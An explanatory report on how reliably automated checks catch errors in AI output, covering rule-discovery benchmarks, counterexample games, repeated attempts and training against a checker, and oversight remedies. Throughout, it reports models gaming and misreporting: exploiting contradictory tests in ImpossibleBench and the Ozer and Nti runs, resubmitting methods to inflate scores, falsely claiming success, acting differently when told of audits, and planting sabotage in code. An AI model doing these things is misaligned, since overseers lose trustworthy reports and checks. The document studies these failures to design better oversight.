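Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, replaced the numbers with words. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". It can propose more sets of three and guess the rule for up to 20 turns. Each of 12 models played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding 75% of the rules, while the best model without step-by-step reasoning found 41%.

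Models that mostly proposed cases that fit their own guess did worse, with a correlation of −0.78 between the share of such tests and the success rate. The share was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. But the researchers drew the first three words from a narrower category than the rule, which makes first guesses too narrow and favours tests outside them. The result therefore doesn't show that testing outside the guess is better for rules in general.

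The correlation doesn't prove that the strategy caused the success, but Jhaveri and colleagues changed the strategy directly, in a version of the task with numbers. One prompt told models to try the opposite of an earlier triple, and another asked them to find both the hidden rule and its complement. The average success rate rose from 42% to 56% for the six models that reason before answering. For the five that don't, the first prompt raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%, so a model has to be able to use the advice. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B also raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though it then tested fewer triples that didn't fit its guess, so strategy isn't the whole explanation.

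The 12 models in Bertolazzi and colleagues' games also served as the oracle, which decides whether three words fit the rule. Most agreed with a human annotator 85% to 95% of the time, and their mistakes had no clear effect on success. A model can be a good enough judge of questions such as whether a skimmer is an animal.

### Counterexamples to definitions

Philosophers test definitions in much the same way. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means repaying debts, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. A counterexample can show that a definition covers too much, as here, or too little. But people can judge the counterexample only by their sense of how to use the word, since there is no hidden rule to consult.

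Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models attack and repair definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. Five people (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) and Claude Opus 4.5 then judged 60 of the counterexamples that Opus had written. The people accepted 32% on average, and Opus accepted 60%.

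Everyone agreed on some cases. "A game is an activity done for fun" fails because a stressed professional who hates poker is still playing a game. Opus accepted children's make-believe without fixed rules as another counterexample, appealing to developmental psychologists, but four of the five people said it isn't a game.

Opus was clearly more lenient than the philosophers and accepted many more counterexamples, but the philosophers also disagreed with one another. The published figures imply that a philosopher accepted about 47% of the counterexamples that Opus accepted and about 49% of those that another philosopher accepted. Opus's approval therefore predicted a philosopher's approval nearly as well as another philosopher's did.

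When judges are this divided, a falsifier's precision depends on who the judges are. One definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three judges accepted the counterexample, one rejected it, and one found the definition ambiguous. Reporting this as a refutation by majority vote would hide the most useful result, that the definition needs clarifying.

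A lenient model can still save work as a first filter. Opus rejected 24 of the 60 counterexamples, and the people agreed with 90% of those rejections. If they had read only the other 36, they would have read 40% less and missed about an eighth of the counterexamples they accepted. They would still have rejected about half of what they read.

Without people to do that, definitions get revised in response to invalid counterexamples. In a longer experiment, three older models took turns for 50 rounds. By Opus's lenient standard, 48% of the counterexamples were valid at the start and 9% at the end. Some decline is natural, since a better definition has fewer flaws to find. But Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after the second round, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. Many of the added words dealt with special cases, and most of the later counterexamples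 that prompted them weren't valid.

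## Claims selected or trained to pass the check

A recall figure only applies to errors like the ones used to measure it. Most experiments use errors that nobody picked to get past the falsifier. But anyone with an AI system can generate a hundred versions of a claim and keep one that passes, and a developer can train a model by rewarding answers that pass. A falsifier that catches 99% of ordinary errors may catch a much smaller share of errors produced in these ways.

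### A hundred attempts

Suppose a falsifier catches each wrong attempt with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. It catches all of 100 wrong attempts with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To reduce the chance that at least one of 100 wrong attempts passes to 1%, the falsifier would need to catch 99.99% of wrong attempts. In Mayo's terms, the check is a severe test of a single attempt but not of the best of 100.

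The harm from this depends on how many problems the AI system can't solve. Suppose it solves 500 of 1,000 problems on the first attempt and can never solve the other 500. With one attempt per problem, 500 right answers and about five wrong ones pass, so 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. With up to 100 attempts per problem, about 317 wrong answers pass, or 39% of those accepted. A reader who sees only the accepted answers can't tell whether the system had one attempt per problem or up to 100.

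Stronger checks hold up better against repeated attempts. A wrong matrix product has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds of Freivalds' check, so 100 attempts have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one through, provided the checker draws new random vectors each time. Extra attempts don't help anyone prove a false statement in Lean, but they give an AI system more chances to find a formal statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

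Repeated attempts also inflate numerical scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents invent training methods to reduce problems such as deception and bias in small language models. They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

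Honest selection causes the same problem. Chen and colleagues note that their best result for each kind of misbehaviour is the highest of roughly 150 scores and therefore biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

### What training does to the remaining errors

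Independent attempts fail at a steady rate, but training can change which errors a model makes. Suppose a falsifier catches every error outside its blind spot, and 1% of a model's errors fall inside it. The model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly. The falsifier catches 396 of the 400 wrong answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate the 604 answers that passed, including the 4 wrong ones.

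If the imitation is perfect, 99.3% of the model's answers will be right. The remaining errors will all be in the falsifier's blind spot, so its recall on this model will have fallen from 99% to zero. Few users would complain, because the model will be much more accurate than before.

On harder questions, the same procedure can make things worse. If only five of 1,000 answers are right, about ten of the 995 wrong ones will pass. A model that learns from the 15 answers that pass will be wrong two thirds of the time, and the falsifier will catch none of its errors. Real training is less simple, because models also learn general skills from correct answers and imitate imperfectly. But it still pushes models toward wrong answers that pass whenever those answers earn the same reward as right ones.

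A benchmark of planted errors wouldn't reveal the change. The falsifier would still catch 99% of those errors, because only the model's errors have changed.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that repeated practice at writing training data against a safety screen eventually produced data that passed it.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

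*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models exploit a check when honest work can't pass it. The study took 103 hard programming problems and 349 repairs to real software, and used a language model to alter the tests to contradict the task. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers, a test might require the program to classify 7 as not prime.

In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. For the software repairs, the researchers confirmed that both the original correct repair and the unrepaired program failed the altered tests.

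The models could read the tests and submit up to ten times. They were instructed not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. Any pass therefore shows that the model exploited the tests, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off programming problems. On the conflicting repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Real tests are more often incomplete than contradictory, and most real tasks have a solution, so these rates don't mean that half of all programs that pass their tests are wrong.

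Allowing several submissions made the problem somewhat worse. Averaged over all the models, it raised the pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary repairs and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones.

Newer models differ widely. In September and October 2026, Ozer and Nti (*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 2026) gave seven models 20 small tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model attempted each task six times, under slightly different conditions. Two AI judges then read the models' reports to the user.

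| Model | Runs in which it exploited the tests | Of these, runs with a clear explanation of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 |

In 97% of the runs in which a model exploited the tests, it had identified the conflict in its written reasoning. Asking a model about its principles beforehand would not have helped much to predict this behaviour. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it took one in 86% of the programming runs.

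The instructions in this experiment were ambiguous because they told the model to follow the specification but also said that the team would accept the work when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that the model should report any conflict, there was no exploitation in any of the 280 further runs.

A one-sentence instruction may not be enough on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting repairs. Nobody has shown whether the newer models would do better on tasks of that size.

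Zhong and colleagues also found that models exploited the tests more often when the original, solvable version of a task was easy. They suggest that a model has to understand a complicated program even to take a shortcut in it. In contrast, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which used difficult but solvable tasks, found that nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. This fits the example of the 1,000 problems, where wrong answers accumulate on the ones the system can't solve. The paper's explanation is that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers and kept it in environments that don't.

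### The argument about automated alignment research

A computer can at least detect a pass on an impossible test. Some AI companies hope to use AI systems for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of this work has no comparable check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that errors in such research will gather where reviewers fail to look. Their argument runs as follows:

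1. Before developers deploy a more capable AI system, they need a reliable estimate of the probability that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own.
2. They can't measure this directly, because they can't safely let the system cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. They have to use indirect tests and judge how much each one shows.
3. These judgments have no answer key, and people make some of them systematically badly.
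4. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. It leaves or even rewards the mistakes that reviewers find convincing.
5. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
6. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such mistakes. Here, the exposure may come only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

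Developers could then be confident and wrong even if no AI system had tried to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human researcher would make them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce more research than people can read carefully, including arguments that people can't follow.

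A set of papers can mislead even if each one is correct. If ten papers all suggest that a system is safe but rest on the same doubtful assumption, a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

The step from premise 4 to premise 5 is sound, for the same reason that the trained model's remaining errors were all ones the falsifier couldn't catch. But that model also became far more accurate on the easier questions, so the step alone doesn't show that AI research will contain more undetected errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is likely to be worse for AI research, partly because of its volume and its unfamiliar mistakes. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, and nobody has measured how much stronger the effect is for AI systems.

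Bowkis and colleagues base their evidence of errors in current models partly on impossible programming tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will produce work that only looks successful, but not that reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

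### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), had already taken a more hopeful view. He agrees that the value of a check depends on who produced the work. A suspect's detailed, consistent alibi is good evidence partly because most people couldn't invent one, and it would be much weaker evidence from someone who could.

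But Carlsmith thinks that people can judge a large part of alignment research well enough, because experiments or formal proofs constrain it, as they do in physics or biology. He is most worried about "conceptual" work, such as overall safety arguments, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

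Researchers could withhold a recent result in string theory from an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reach the same result with the system's help. They could also hide mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people catch them. Or they could train a system on easy problems and see how it behaves on harder ones that they can still check. This would give them evidence of how it will behave on problems they can't check.

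Chen and colleagues' results support the first half of this plan. Their agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour they worked on, and on the seven for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. All ten problems already had benchmarks, so the agents had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

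The second half remains untested. Bowkis and colleagues object that a method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them, and that when people divide a hard judgment into parts, some parts will still be hard judgments. Carlsmith admits that his methods may not extend far enough, and most of his argument assumes that the AI systems aren't deliberately sabotaging the research. The two sides want many of the same experiments and disagree mainly about how well success on checkable questions will predict success on the rest.

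### Checks withheld from training

The most direct remedy is to keep some checks away from whoever produces the claims. Chen and colleagues' agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks used for scoring but never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about an additional benchmark. The highest-ranked method for each kind of misbehaviour also beat the untrained model on this additional benchmark in all ten cases. Beating an untrained model is a weak test, but methods that merely exploited the scored benchmarks would probably not have passed it all ten times.

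Variety in the visible checks helped too. The agents' score was a geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. In a separate experiment, agents that worked on only one benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to others.

Zhong and colleagues tested the remedy on programs. Hiding the tests reduced exploitation to almost zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks, because honest programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Giving the models read-only access to the tests preserved their ordinary performance but prevented only some of the exploitation. Letting models stop and ask for a person when they thought a task was faulty reduced GPT-5's exploitation rate on the conflicting repairs from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

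A withheld check gives less protection the more often a developer retries against it, even if the model never sees the check. Suppose it catches 90% of the errors that get past the visible checks. If the developer trains a new version after each failure, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten faulty versions will pass.

A final check can also miss the problem. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as what it later found.

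### Planted errors in the live stream

Benchmarks of planted errors measure a falsifier once, on a fixed collection. A developer could instead mix planted errors into the claims the falsifier checks every day, keep a secret list of them, and remove them afterwards. The developer would notice if recall fell over time. By the 3/n rule, a falsifier that catches all of 300 planted errors probably misses fewer than 1% of errors of that kind.

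Recall on planted errors measures only how well the falsifier catches errors of that kind. If the producer has been trained against the falsifier, its own errors may look nothing like the planted ones, and they could all pass while recall on the planted ones stays at 99%. It may be better to plant tasks with known answers, because any wrong answers then come from the producer itself. An impossible task also works, because any pass is wrong. Anthropic has included a task with no permitted solution in its pre-release tests, though a model might recognise such a task and behave differently.

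Bowkis and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a related experiment in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The closest test so far used 11 sets of code from AI safety research that contained deliberate sabotage. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), the best AI auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77, and people with AI assistance did slightly worse. This means the auditor would rate a sabotaged project as more suspicious than a sound one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That isn't accurate enough to clear a project based on the auditor's judgment alone.

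### Random expert audits

Experts can also examine a random sample of the claims that passed. Because the sample is random, a producer can't avoid this audit by learning what the automatic check overlooks. If 2% of accepted claims are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 10%, so audits are much better at detecting widespread failure than a single disastrous error.

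The experts also have to recognise the error, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they will. The result on sabotaged code gives this doubt some support. An audit works best where experts can do something that the original check didn't, such as rerun an experiment or look at the raw data.

Telling a model that its work will be audited may change its behaviour. In half of their runs, Ozer and Nti told the model that a human auditor would review every change to its files. Kimi K3 exploited the tests in 57 of 60 runs without this notice and 26 of 60 with it, and GPT-5.6's rate fell from 97% to 75%. The other three models that exploited the tests changed little or not at all. These comparisons between models weren't planned in advance. The notice also said that every change would be reviewed, whereas a random audit would cover only some of the work. If a developer trains the model on the auditors'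 verdicts, the model can learn to pass the audit too.

### Checkers built differently from the producer

A checker that shares the producer's blind spots is the easiest to get past, and models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Using judges from different model families also doesn't make their verdicts reliable. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models with internet access to rebuild existing programs without cheating, and had nine AI judges from three model families look for violations. By majority vote, the judges flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the model had looked up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks. Such disagreements can help a person decide which tasks to review, though they don't show which judge is right.

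Zhong and colleagues' experiment is a better test of accuracy, because every pass on an impossible task is known to be a violation. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the violations on the small programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. They sometimes accepted the model's plausible excuse for its solution. A judge from another company might well accept the same excuse, since it would also be a language model reading text.

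Checkers that use a different method are more promising. For example, a program that runs the code on new inputs isn't influenced by the model's explanation of the code, so learning to write convincing explanations doesn't help a model pass. The program can still miss errors.
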